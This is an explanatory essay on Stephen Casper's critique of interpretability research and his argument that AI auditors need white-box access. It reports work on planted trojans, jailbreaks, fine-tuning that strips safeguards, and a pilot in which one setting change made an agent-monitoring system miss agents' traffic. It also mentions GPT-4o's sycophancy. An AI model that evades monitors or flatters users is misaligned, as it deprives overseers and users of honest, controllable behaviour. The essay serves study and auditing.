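# Stephen Casper's engineering critique of interpretability and his case for white-box AI audits

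## Casper's standard for useful interpretability research

Stephen Casper is a computer scientist who works on the safety and oversight of AI systems. Harvard Kennedy School lists him as an assistant professor of public policy. He earned his doctorate at MIT and was a resident researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. Two of his works appear to conflict. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), a series of twelve posts on a forum for AI safety researchers, he argued that research into the inner workings of neural networks was badly tested and had given engineers few tools worth using. A year later, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that outside inspectors need access to those inner workings to do their job properly. It is not obvious why inspectors should want this access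 if the tools for studying a model's inner workings are so poor.

Both arguments use a few technical terms. A neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts bit by bit. Its activations are the values it computes while turning a particular input into an output. A gradient measures how much a small change in an input or a weight would change some result. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples.

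Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained model produces its outputs, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to work out the computations inside the network. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four senses in which people use the second term, from a narrow technical one that requires a causal claim to a cultural one that refers to a community of researchers. One common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen piece of information from a model's activations. Another is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features", which researchers then try to label. A trojan is a flaw planted in a model so that it misbehaves when a particular trigger appears in the input. An AI audit is a structured evaluation of an AI system against stated criteria, usually by outsiders.

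### Judging an explanation by its use

Casper's 2023 argument starts from the difficulty of checking explanations of neural networks. If a researcher reports that a group of neurons in a language model detects sarcasm, there is no answer key to check the report against, because nobody wrote the network's program and researchers disagree about what a good explanation should achieve. Casper therefore adopted an engineer's standard, under which an explanation is good to the extent that somebody can use it.

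Casper illustrated the standard with a single neuron in an image classifier. A researcher runs feature visualisation, a technique that generates pictures to which a chosen neuron responds strongly, and the pictures look like dogs. If the researcher then concludes that the tool works and has found the dog neuron, they are evaluating the tool by intuition. Casper accepted the dog neuron as a hypothesis, but he objected that researchers often stop there and present it as a conclusion.

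Suppose the researcher then feeds the network a batch of photographs and finds that the neuron does respond more to dogs than to other things. This measurement tests a prediction that could have failed, but Casper still called this kind of evaluation weak and ad hoc. A neuron can respond to dogs in one set of photographs while doing something much more complicated, and the finding has not yet helped anyone do anything practical.

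Casper would be satisfied by success at a useful task. For example, a researcher might delete a neuron that seems to recognise dogs and find that the network can no longer classify dogs, even in kinds of pictures unlike its training data, but does as well as before on everything else. This result doesn't explain how the neuron recognises dogs, but it is enough for an engineer because it lets someone change the network's behaviour in a way they chose in advance.

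Casper also worried that bad evaluation would lead a field to favour the wrong methods over time. If researchers reward explanations that feel satisfying, they will favour methods suited to mechanisms that a person can grasp easily, and the failures that matter most for safety are unlikely to be that simple. If they show only their best-looking examples, they will favour methods that do well in the best case, when safety needs methods that do well in the average or worst case. Quantitative measures can mislead too, because a team that invents its own measure can pick one that makes its method look good, and some teams score a tool on the same quantity they trained it to optimise. Casper offered a 2021 paper of his own, on clusters of neurons, as an example of weak testing.

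He proposed that researchers test their tools on tasks of three sorts instead:

- predicting how a model will behave on new inputs, which includes finding the trigger of a trojan;
- guiding an edit to the model, for example to remove a trojan cleanly;
- replacing the network, or a part of it, with something simpler that does the same job, such as a short program or a decision tree.

He and several co-authors had just built a benchmark of this kind around planted trojans.

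A tool can pass such a test and still be a poor choice, if some duller method does the job better. Casper made the point with a parable about a real failure. In 2015 Google's photo software labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. In the parable Alice, a gifted mechanistic researcher, traces the neurons that seem to handle human and gorilla faces and writes a paper with five types of evidence for her account. Someone then edits the model as her account suggests, and it starts labelling gorillas as humans. Bob knows nothing about neural networks. He looks through the training data, notices how few Black people are in it, and suggests retraining on a more representative set, which mostly fixes the problem. Casper wrote the story, so Bob's victory is no evidence of how often the Bobs win. (A reader pointed out beneath the post that Google's actual remedy, at least as of 2018, was cruder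 than either: the software stopped labelling anything as a gorilla.)

Casper concluded that interpretability tools should be held to the same standard as other tools for studying models. Test-set accuracy, adversarial inputs, inspection of the training data and circuit diagrams are all ways of learning about a model, and they compete with one another. Casper said that the word "interpretability" loses most of its importance under this standard. The standard also eases the apparent conflict between his critique and the audit paper, because an auditor with access to a model's internals can use gradients or fine-tuning to bring out bad behaviour without explaining any neurons.

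A 2023 database listed 5,199 papers on interpretability. To gauge how common weak evaluation was without hand-picking examples, Casper searched the titles of papers accepted in 2021 by NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, for the word "interpretability". He found four papers and judged that none had tied its method to anything of practical value. One studied how individual training images influence a type of image-generating model, using small standard datasets and no baseline, meaning no simpler or standard method for comparison. Another introduced a logical language for stating properties of models, and its only experiments measured running time on decision trees. The third presented a method for speeding up image models that also produced heat maps of the important parts of a picture, and it called these obviously better than other people's based only on visual inspection. The fourth evaluated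 its heat maps quantitatively but compared them only with a random baseline.

The search was fair, but four papers are weak evidence. If only half of all interpretability papers had this defect, all four papers in a random sample would still have it about one time in sixteen. Many interpretability papers also don't have the word in their titles, and Casper was the only judge. The paper on logic was theoretical and did not concern neural networks. None of the four was an example of the mechanistic work that he later criticised most sharply.

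### The charges against mechanistic interpretability

That criticism applied to Casper's own peers, researchers who had taken up mechanistic interpretability because they feared what advanced AI might do. He called their work valuable, praised some papers for their thoroughness, and said that not every criticism fits every paper.

Casper first criticised cherry-picked examples. An influential 2017 article on feature visualisation opened with striking generated images that anyone could describe. Casper, who often uses the technique, pointed readers to a public library of such images, where typical ones are much harder to make out. The article also supported its interpretation of one neuron with photographs that strongly activate it, and he asked why researchers should not simply use the photographs. When other researchers had people predict a neuron's responses from either generated images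 or photographs, the photographs worked better. In reply to a reader, Casper accepted that the generated images can add something to the photographs. Cherry-picking is a greater problem in large networks, because they contain so many possible sub-networks that anyone who examines enough of them will find a few that seem easy to interpret. Casper cited a 2020 experiment in which researchers took networks with random weights and made them able to do a task only by deleting connections. A sub-network that performs a task in isolation may therefore not perform it within the full network.

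His most concrete complaint was about toy problems. Researchers had explained how a small network does clock arithmetic, how an image model detects curves, and how language models use components called induction heads to repeat a word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. One team had studied how GPT-2 small, a real but modest language model, completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. In the team's explanation, the model collects the names, removes any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left, which is Mary.

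Casper tried another sentence, in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, and the model must name the person Bob gives roller skates to. Bob and Charlie each occur twice, so the three steps give Alice, but GPT-2 small correctly answers Charlie. This counterexample shows that the team had explained how the model handles a narrow family of sentences, but not its wider ability. Casper suspected that researchers were choosing tasks because the results would come out well, since the papers gave no reasons for the choice. He added that if a person can write a simple program for a task, nobody needs a neural network for it.

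Even these small results took experts a great deal of manual work, and he saw no sign that they had led to competitive tools. He listed results that other researchers had already achieved by other means, such as finding and disabling neurons responsible for biases, or rediscovering trojans. He then asked readers how impressed they would be to hear that mechanistic researchers had done the same by studying circuits. In his view, anyone who would be very impressed was judging mechanistic work by a lower standard.

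Casper's charge about labour rests on an argument about which part of the work is difficult, which he set out in a May 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. To explain a network mechanistically, researchers must propose a mechanism and then check whether the network works that way. Casper thought the checking was manageable. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had developed a method called causal scrubbing for measuring how well a proposed mechanism matches a network's computations.

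Proposing a mechanism means solving a problem that computer scientists have long known to be hard, whatever the researcher starts from. A researcher who starts from a description of the task faces program synthesis, which is writing a program to fit a specification. One who starts from examples of the network's inputs and outputs faces program induction, which is guessing a program from what it does. Starting from the weights is like translating between programming languages, where the original is a mass of unlabelled numbers. Casper thought mechanistic researchers had avoided the difficulty by picking tasks whose solution a person could guess, and he did not expect advanced systems to fail in ways that are so easy to guess. He concluded that automating the production of hypotheses was the only mechanistic work the safety community should prioritise.

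Filan doubted that the problem is quite so hard. A researcher has the task, the examples and the weights, and programmers already use tools such as type checkers to catch certain errors without understanding the whole program. Casper liked the suggestion and agreed that the extra information helps in practice, though he knew of no theoretical result showing that it removes the difficulty. A reader of the sequence thought full automation was too high a bar and proposed that people could stay involved as long as their labour grows far more slowly than the network. This weaker requirement fits Casper's argument better than full automation does, since manual work blocks progress only if larger models require more of it.

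### What defenders answered, and what they conceded

Most of these criticisms concern what mechanistic research had not yet achieved, so their strength depends largely on how soon results should have been expected. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued for patience in reply to another critic, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie. Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, published in August 2023, attacked nearly every argument that such research would make AI safer. Segerie admitted to erring on the side of claims that were too strong, and he thanked Casper among others for feedback. Ngo replied that this was the wrong way to reason about new science. Nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and Galileo would have had trouble justifying astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo thought interpretability was worth pursuing because it seemed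 the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, although he granted that too many junior researchers were probably working on it.

Segerie answered that this argument would protect any research programme from scrutiny. He has a point, since electricity and astronomy are examples picked after the fact, and defenders of a programme that led nowhere could have made the same argument at the time. But Ngo's objection applies less to Casper than to Segerie, because Casper never asked for exploratory work to stop. He asked that it not take up most of the effort, and that the people doing it be able to explain how it might lead to something practical. He gave Filan three reasons for leaning towards applications: powerful systems might arrive soon, the safety community already heavily favoured basic research, and it is hard to tell whether basic research is making progress until somebody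 applies it. He said people had been making similar promises for basic understanding since about 2017, without remarkable progress.

A reader of the sequence gave a more specific reason for the delay. Networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap, which researchers call superposition, and researchers can't work out the circuits of larger models until someone can separate the overlapping concepts. If so, the lack of tools in 2023 was weak evidence against the whole approach. Segerie later said that some of the claims in his post were now incorrect and that he rated the field's chances higher, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, which are an attempt to separate these concepts. Casper made public forecasts about sparse autoencoders.

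The dispute continued in 2025. In April, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay in which he called for more mechanistic research and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. A month later, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) made the sceptical case to general readers in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*.

That August, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts (2025) gave the fullest reply to sceptics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, which offers cases where analysis led to better models. Casper had counted the work on induction heads among the toy problems, but Potts credits their discovery with leading to better state space models, which compete with the standard design for language models. This is much the sort of benefit that Ngo had said nobody could foresee. Potts also credits careful study of how models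 represent word order with helping to make today's very long inputs possible. Some of his cases count as interpretability only if the term covers informal analysis and trial and error, but Casper defined the field just as broadly, so he could hardly exclude them.

All of these gains made models work better, but Potts conceded that he still had no success story for safety. That admission carries more weight from an advocate of interpretability than it would from Casper. Potts's test case was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic towards its users in 2025. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit behind the problem or used one to detect it early. Potts wrote that if his livelihood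 depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely in the near term on a massive amount of adversarial testing of its behaviour, and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

Mechanistic researchers had by then conceded much of the argument about method. In January 2025 Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations (2025) reviewed the state of the field in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that September. They acknowledged that researchers had taken hypotheses for conclusions, that a claim of usefulness needs a fair baseline, and that evidence from toy models has its limits. Casper was a co-author, so the review is not an independent verdict on his critique. But Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy were co-authors too, and Casper had used Nanda's work on clock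 arithmetic and Conmy's on the Mary-and-John sentences as examples of what was wrong. None of them gave up on the programme. They agreed with Casper about how to assess its prospects, though they were more optimistic than his gloomier readers.

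## Tests on planted flaws and forecasts about sparse autoencoders

The trojan benchmark gave interpretability tools a task with a known answer. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve trojans in an image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They did this by fine-tuning it on data in which they had tampered with a tiny share of the images. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into a photograph. A smiley emoji, for example, made the network label almost anything a bullfrog. Another four were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin. The last four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which the network learned to associate with cicadas. The tampering lowered the network's accuracy on clean images by only 2.9 percentage points.

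### Twelve planted trojans

Engineers usually check a classifier on a test set, labelled examples kept out of training. A test set exposes a flaw only if it contains inputs that trigger it. One of the trojans made the network label a picture of a wallet as an orangutan when a green star appeared on it, which ordinary photographs of wallets would not reveal. Tools for studying a network's internals could be most useful for flaws of this sort, but when a flaw is natural and unknown, nobody can check whether the tool has described it correctly. Researchers who plant a trojan know what the flaw is, so they can check the answers of people who use the tool without being told.

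Most interpretability tools could not do the task, because they explain how a network handles an image that the user already has. Casper and his co-authors made the task easier for sixteen of these tools by supplying images with the trigger visible, and measured how well each tool highlighted it. Most struggled to beat an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the network.

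The main experiment used nine tools that search for revealing images without needing examples of the trigger. Each tool supplied ten pictures per trojan, and its own group of 100 people used them to try to pick the trigger from eight options. Another group saw the pictures from all nine tools at once. Random guessing would score 12.5%. Two versions of feature visualisation scored 12%, the best single tool 47%, and all nine tools together 49%.

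Results varied widely between trojans, which the averages don't show. With the best tool's pictures, 98% of people identified the fork but only 1% identified a style based on jaguar fur. People who saw all nine sets of pictures did no better than chance on the four style triggers and clearly worse on three of them, so the pictures must have misled them. Casper concluded that engineers should build a toolbox instead of looking for a single best method. He may be right, but the combined set's lead over the best single tool was not statistically significant. Adding pictures could also reduce accuracy. With one tool's pictures alone, 97% of people identified the smiley emoji, compared with 70% of those who saw all nine sets.

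The strongest tools came from research on adversarial attacks, which looks for inputs that fool a network. These tools need the network's gradients but don't require anyone to work out what its neurons do. Visualising neurons inside the network helped people less than visualising the output neuron for the relevant class.

The test is still small, covering twelve trojans in one network. Casper and colleagues noted that planted trojans create unusually strong associations, so finding them may be much easier than finding natural flaws. A working engineer also has no list of eight options to choose from. The experiment also didn't test the method Bob uses in Casper's parable, which is to look through the training data. The tampered images were in the network's training data, so by Casper's own standard the comparison should have included Bob's method.

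A competition built on the benchmark ended in March 2024. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) reported in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that one team had beaten the 49% record by improving one of the original attack methods. Entrants could also use any method to look for four secret trojans triggered by everyday objects. Two of the five entries found all four. Both compared the tampered network with a clean one, which helps a great deal, but someone inspecting a real system may not have a clean network. The style triggers remained unsolved.

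### Two puzzles for mechanistic researchers

None of this tested the laborious work on circuits that Casper had criticised most sharply. In February 2023 he set a test for that work by training two small networks on labels produced by a secret rule and challenging mechanistic researchers to recover the rule. Because he chose the networks, the researchers could not pick ones that suited their methods. Casper reported in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn together solved both challenges within months.

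The first network gave images of handwritten digits one label if they were very close to or very far from a reference image, and the other label if they were in between. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that the network had developed detectors and "anti-detectors" for the reference image, and they checked this account with causal scrubbing. Casper called their work a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. He regretted publishing the reference image as a hint, because it let someone else find the rule just by playing with the model, but he was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it.

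The second network was trained to sort pairs of numbers into two categories using an arbitrary, complicated arithmetic rule. The solvers explained how it computed its answers but did not recover the rule. They argued in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* that recovering it would be intractable because the network had never learned it and instead labelled new pairs by interpolating from nearby ones.

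Casper accepted this as a solution "with an asterisk" but found it a reason for pessimism. Much mechanistic work assumes that a trained network contains something like a tidy program. If networks mostly interpolate between examples, there may be no such program to find, and he expected attempts to understand realistic networks thoroughly to make very limited progress. One toy network is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, though he also pointed to theoretical work. The solutions to the two puzzles are better evidence that he had underestimated the researchers, since he admitted that he had expected both puzzles to remain unsolved for longer.

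### Ten forecasts and a charge of safety washing

By 2024 much of the field's hope rested on sparse autoencoders. On 5 May Casper published ten predictions, each with a probability, about Anthropic's next paper on them. The paper appeared later that month and applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. Casper assessed his predictions the same day in *EIS XIII* (2024), an addition to his sequence.

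| What the paper would do | Probability | Happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Have people judge whether the inputs that activate a feature look coherent | 99% | Yes |
| Turn hand-picked features up or down to change the model's output | 95% | Yes |
| Give a cherry-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tune the model through the autoencoder and beat standard cheap methods | 20% | No |
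| Show that a model running through its autoencoder loses abilities absent from the autoencoder's training data | 20% | No |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was present in that data, competitively with other methods | 25% | No |
| Find and fix a new flaw that was absent from that data | 5% | No |
| Use the autoencoder to detect anomalies without examples of them | 15% | No |
| Train the model to withstand disturbances to the autoencoder's features | 10% | No |
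| Make arbitrary edits that nobody had picked for their ease | 5% | No |

Casper then scored the paper against his expectations. For each prediction with probability *p*, he added 1 − *p* if the paper did the thing and subtracted *p* if it did not. The total is the number of things the paper did minus the number he had expected (the sum of his probabilities), or 3 − 3.74 = −0.74.

The score is a poor measure of Casper's skill as a forecaster. He forecast well here, since everything he rated above 50% happened and nothing else did. The score is also weak evidence that the paper was disappointing. If the ten outcomes were independent, his own probabilities implied about a one-in-three chance that none of the last seven would happen. The score weights a routine demonstration as heavily as a breakthrough, and it depends on the forecaster's expectations, so a critic who expected less would have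 given the same paper a better score.

A follow-up question on the play-money prediction site Manifold, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, would resolve to "yes" if researchers publicly did at least eight of the ten things within a year, on a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. It resolved to "no" in June 2025, after its creator presumed this had not happened and invited objections. Three of the ten had already been done, so four more would still have meant a "no".

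More harshly, Casper wondered in the post whether "safety washing", the use of safety research to improve a company's image, explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did. He praised the experiments as brilliant but complained that the paper made sweeping claims, left out earlier research on misleading interpretations, and compared its edits with no baselines. Anthropic did not submit such work to peer review, and it promoted each result heavily. Casper thought this publicity had contributed to a policy memo's claim that researchers had solved the problem of unexplainable AI.

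Readers traced that claim to letters from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz to the British parliament and President Biden. One reader blamed the firm for the error, since Anthropic's researchers had always said that much remained to be done. Casper called this basically fair but thought that overconfident claims in papers helped such misconceptions spread. Another reader defended the research, arguing that it is important to know whether a technique works on large models and that outsiders could not run that experiment. Others shared Casper's concerns. One had looked at the feature that Anthropic associated with dangerous AI and found strongly relevant passages that barely activated it, which would be a serious fault in a detector of bad behaviour.

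Casper's criticism of the evidence is stronger than his suspicion about motive. Missing baselines and excited announcements are just as common among researchers who sincerely believe in their work, and he offered no way to tell the two explanations apart. Within a year, Anthropic also ran a more practical test, in which teams searched a model for a flaw that colleagues had hidden in it.

### Casper's turn to optimism

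In October 2024 Casper sorted interpretability work into five tiers of rigour:

1. "Pontification", in which researchers present a hypothesis about a model as a finding.
2. Basic science, in which they use the hypothesis to make a prediction and the prediction comes true.
3. Toy demonstrations of a useful type of task, under conditions that favour the tool.
4. Useful engineering, in which the tool does a practical job that other methods can't do as well.
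5. A net benefit for safety.

He placed the best recent work on sparse autoencoders high in the third tier. He thought nobody had reached the fifth tier and that researchers had barely entered the fourth, with a 2023 study that extracted new chess concepts from DeepMind's AlphaZero and taught them to skilled players.

The last tier includes a condition that his original standard lacked. A tool that helps engineers understand models may also help them build more powerful ones, and Casper had very little confidence that the leading companies would use interpretability only for good. He expected defenders to have an advantage, because removing an ability from a model mechanistically should be easier than adding one. But he wondered whether he should have worried less about the field failing and more about the effects of its success.

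He now thought success might be close. Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, had opened a prediction market on whether sparse autoencoders or similar methods would beat baselines on a practical task within a year. The market stood at 63%, which Casper thought too low. He also made eight new predictions about the next paper on the subject from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He gave the highest probability, 60%, to the prediction that the paper's method would find and fix a harmful behaviour as well as standard methods could.

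Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected to tying forecasts to "the next paper". He wrote that if his team got a good result on any of the eight achievements, it would probably publish that result alone, and that the next paper might also be about something else. He recommended forecasting what would happen by a fixed date. Casper replied that his probabilities added up to 1.65 achievements, which seemed reasonable to him, but he promised not to complain much about a paper that did one thing really well. Shah's objection also applies to the May forecasts, since that score penalised Anthropic for every experiment it left for another paper.

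### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Later results did not support Casper's optimism. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team including Smith, Rajamanoharan, Shah and Nanda published negative results from using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised with tricks that were absent from the training data. The team had hoped that a probe limited to a few autoencoder features would pick up the real concept and ignore accidental patterns. An ordinary probe on the model's activations was nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A probe on a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples, and one on about twenty features fitted them but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new tricks. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

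The autoencoders did help the team notice accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples. Removing these differences probably helped the ordinary probe too, which made the comparison a little unfair to the autoencoders. Because of its own failures and similar ones elsewhere, the team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as one tool among several. The clearest successes against baselines were in narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text.

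Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes under a wider range of difficult conditions. Autoencoders did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. Simple methods could also find accidental patterns in data, the use that had looked promising at Google DeepMind. The researchers wrote in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that they had repeatedly been fooled at first by promising results, and that the gains disappeared once they found a strong baseline. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both this study and Google DeepMind's, so the two are not fully independent.

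*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) covered a different use, steering, which means changing a model's internal values so that its answers bring in a chosen concept. It tested methods on two small Google models, with 500 concepts per task. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall grade was their harmonic mean, which is zero if any of them is zero. Simply asking the model to mention the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. Other methods also beat them at detecting concepts. One of the best just subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. The concepts came from the autoencoders' own lists of labelled features, which should have favoured them. Christopher Potts, the defender of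 interpretability, was one of the researchers.

Those labels may have been the problem, since language models wrote them and could have misdescribed the features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead matched features to tags that people had put on posts in online forums, such as "baseball", and kept the best matches. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. The autoencoders then scored close to what Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, although prompting still scored higher.

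This improvement suggests that the earlier test partly measured bad labels. But Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the older study, which used different concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, so they may have been easier, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Keeping the best matches shows only that some features steer well, but an engineer needs to steer towards whatever concept the job requires. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to a model, more useful for research than in products.

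*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether autoencoders find a model's real concepts. On artificial data whose true features the researchers knew, the autoencoders captured 71% of the variation but recovered only 9% of the features. On activations from real models, the researchers compared trained autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed part of the system at random values, and the partly random versions matched the trained ones on interpretability. Artificial data may be a poor guide to language models, but the second finding bears directly on the experiments at the top of Casper's table. If features from a partly random autoencoder look just as meaningful as those from a trained one, a meaningful-looking feature is very weak evidence that training has discovered anything.

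Researchers have started to build the shared tests that Casper wanted. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for mechanistic methods with four tasks and five models. In December 2025, Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team was no longer aiming to fully reverse-engineer models and would choose work it could check on measurable tasks connected to safety. He cited an Anthropic study of whether a Claude model recognized that it was being tested, in which simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. Nanda's team now judges its projects much as Casper recommended in 2023.

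## Why auditors need access to a model's internals, and what access they get

In early 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading AI models could do little more than send questions and read the answers. Casper and his colleagues wrote their audit paper partly because they feared that regulators would make this limited access a permanent standard. Companies had lobbied for such limits. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as input-output auditing. Casper and his colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated and explained what auditors would miss if they accepted it.

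### Levels of access

They borrowed the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and added two categories of their own.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Techniques it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Test sets; attacks that people write by hand; attacks found by searching without gradients; attacks developed on a different model |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words | All of the above, plus attacks guided by those probabilities |
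| De facto white-box | Permission to run any analysis indirectly, without copying the weights | All of the above, plus attacks guided by gradients, hybrid attacks, attacks on activations, mechanistic interpretability and fine-tuning |
| White-box | The whole system | All of the above, plus copying the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Information about how the developer built and deployed the system | Reviews of methods and data; use of the source code; tests that fill gaps in the developer's own |

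Grey-box access varies, and the table shows only one common version. The most permissive version is de facto white-box access, which lets auditors do everything except copy the weights. They can still run every test in the table that white-box access allows, even if the weights never leave the developer's servers. Outside-the-box access is independent of the other levels. An auditor with all the documents and no access to the model could review the training data but couldn't run any tests.

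### What black-box tests miss

A black-box auditor has far too many possible inputs to try, so they have to guess which ones matter. Guessing is an unreliable way to find trojans or jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards). Test results can also mislead, because a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the flaw they were meant to detect.

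Black-box access also prevents auditors from testing a system's parts separately. Companies can add filters that block certain requests to a model or certain answers from it. If a dangerous request is refused, the auditor can't tell whether the model or a filter was responsible. That matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief can run the model without the filter. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't settle the question, because language models tend to explain their decisions inaccurately.

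### Attacks, fine-tuning and interpretability

Auditors use adversarial attacks to learn how badly a system can behave. A gradient shows which small change to the input would push the model most strongly towards a failure. An auditor without gradients has to work by trial and error. For image models, the advantage is large enough that gradient-based attacks dominate the field. Gradients are harder to use on text because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so researchers rely on approximations.

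Casper and colleagues admitted that some black-box attacks on language models, including handwritten prompts, are competitive with white-box ones. They wanted auditors to be able to use both kinds because gradient methods find strings of apparent gibberish that a person would be very unlikely to think of. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as gradient-based attacks on openly available models and then also worked on the closed ones. This supports the value of gradients but slightly weakens the case for access, because the researchers couldn't see the internals of either closed model.

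An auditor can also disturb a model's activations directly, without changing the input. Some failures are easier to reach this way, because a model represents concepts more abstractly in its activations than in pixels or words. Activations are also continuous, so gradients work on them without approximation. If the model behaves well under such disturbances, the auditor has better grounds for confidence about its worst behaviour. A failure is harder to judge, because there may be no real input that would produce the disturbed activations. Studies have linked resistance to these attacks with resistance to ordinary ones, but those studies used image models.

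Fine-tuning lets an auditor look for harmful abilities that a model still has but has been trained not to use. Large models can learn how to commit crimes from internet text. Developers then train them not to use that knowledge, but this often hides an ability without removing it. Several research teams have almost entirely undone the safeguards of language models by fine-tuning the models on a small number of harmful examples. Auditors most need to run this check when other people will also be able to fine-tune the model, because the developer publishes the weights, sells fine-tuning as a service or suffers a leak. The auditor has to show that the extra training revealed an ability and did not teach it, which is easier when the training was brief.

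Interpretability could help auditors check whether a model represents a particular concept, trace a failure to the components responsible, and explain the model's decisions to the people they affect. In some jurisdictions, those people have a right to an explanation.

### What data, code and internal tests add

In Casper's parable about the mislabelled photographs, Bob solves the problem by looking through the training data. The audit paper would call this outside-the-box access. It cites real cases in which researchers examined widely used training datasets and found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse, that others had overlooked.

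Access to the developer's code saves auditors time. A developer may have spent months finding settings that make fine-tuning work, and an auditor without those settings has to repeat the search. Internal test results let auditors concentrate on what the developer has not tested, and show how the developer responded to bad results.

Some flaws are in the systems around a model rather than in the model itself. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which Casper co-authored, describes a pilot at Anthropic in March 2026. One employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, so it was much less likely to monitor them. METR said the flaw was "highly non-obvious"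 to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An auditor with only the model's weights could not have found it.

### Can activations rule out sycophancy?

Casper and his colleagues illustrated the benefits of interpretability with the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. An auditor with black-box access can only produce sample conversations and look for pandering. If the auditor also had access to the model's activations, they could try to train a classifier on them to tell whether the user has revealed that they are conservative or liberal. If no classifier could do this, Casper and his colleagues wrote, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the model will reliably not pander in this way.

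The logic is sound. A model computes its answer from its activations, so the user's politics can affect the answer only by affecting the activations first. Let *U* be the user's politics, *A* all the activations that feed into the answer, and *Y* the answer. Information theory then gives

*I*(*U*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*U*; *A*),

where *I*(*U*; *A*) measures how much the activations reveal about the user's politics. If they reveal nothing, the right-hand side is zero and the answers cannot depend on the user's politics, at least in the kinds of conversation the auditor sampled.

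But auditors can't try every possible classifier. In practice they train one or a few probes, often on the activations at a single point in the network. If a probe fails, the information may be somewhere else or in a form too complicated for that probe to read, or the auditor may have used too few examples. A probe's accuracy can show that activations carry at least a certain amount of information, but the argument depends on an upper limit to that amount.

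The condition will also rarely hold. If a user mentions that they are conservative, any competent language model can repeat this when asked, so the information must be somewhere in its activations. A good enough probe should therefore succeed on almost every capable model, sycophantic or not. Its success doesn't show that the model uses the information to answer other questions, since a model may encode a user's politics and still give everyone the same answer about tax policy.

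To find out, the auditor has to change either the activations or the conversation. They could alter the activations so that the model represents a conservative user as a liberal one, and see whether its answers change. They could also send pairs of conversations that differ only in the user's stated politics, and compare the answers. The second test needs only black-box access and measures pandering directly, but it can't cover conversations nobody thought to try. So in this example, the activations are more useful for explaining pandering the auditor has already found than for ruling it out.

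### How the paper fits Casper's critique

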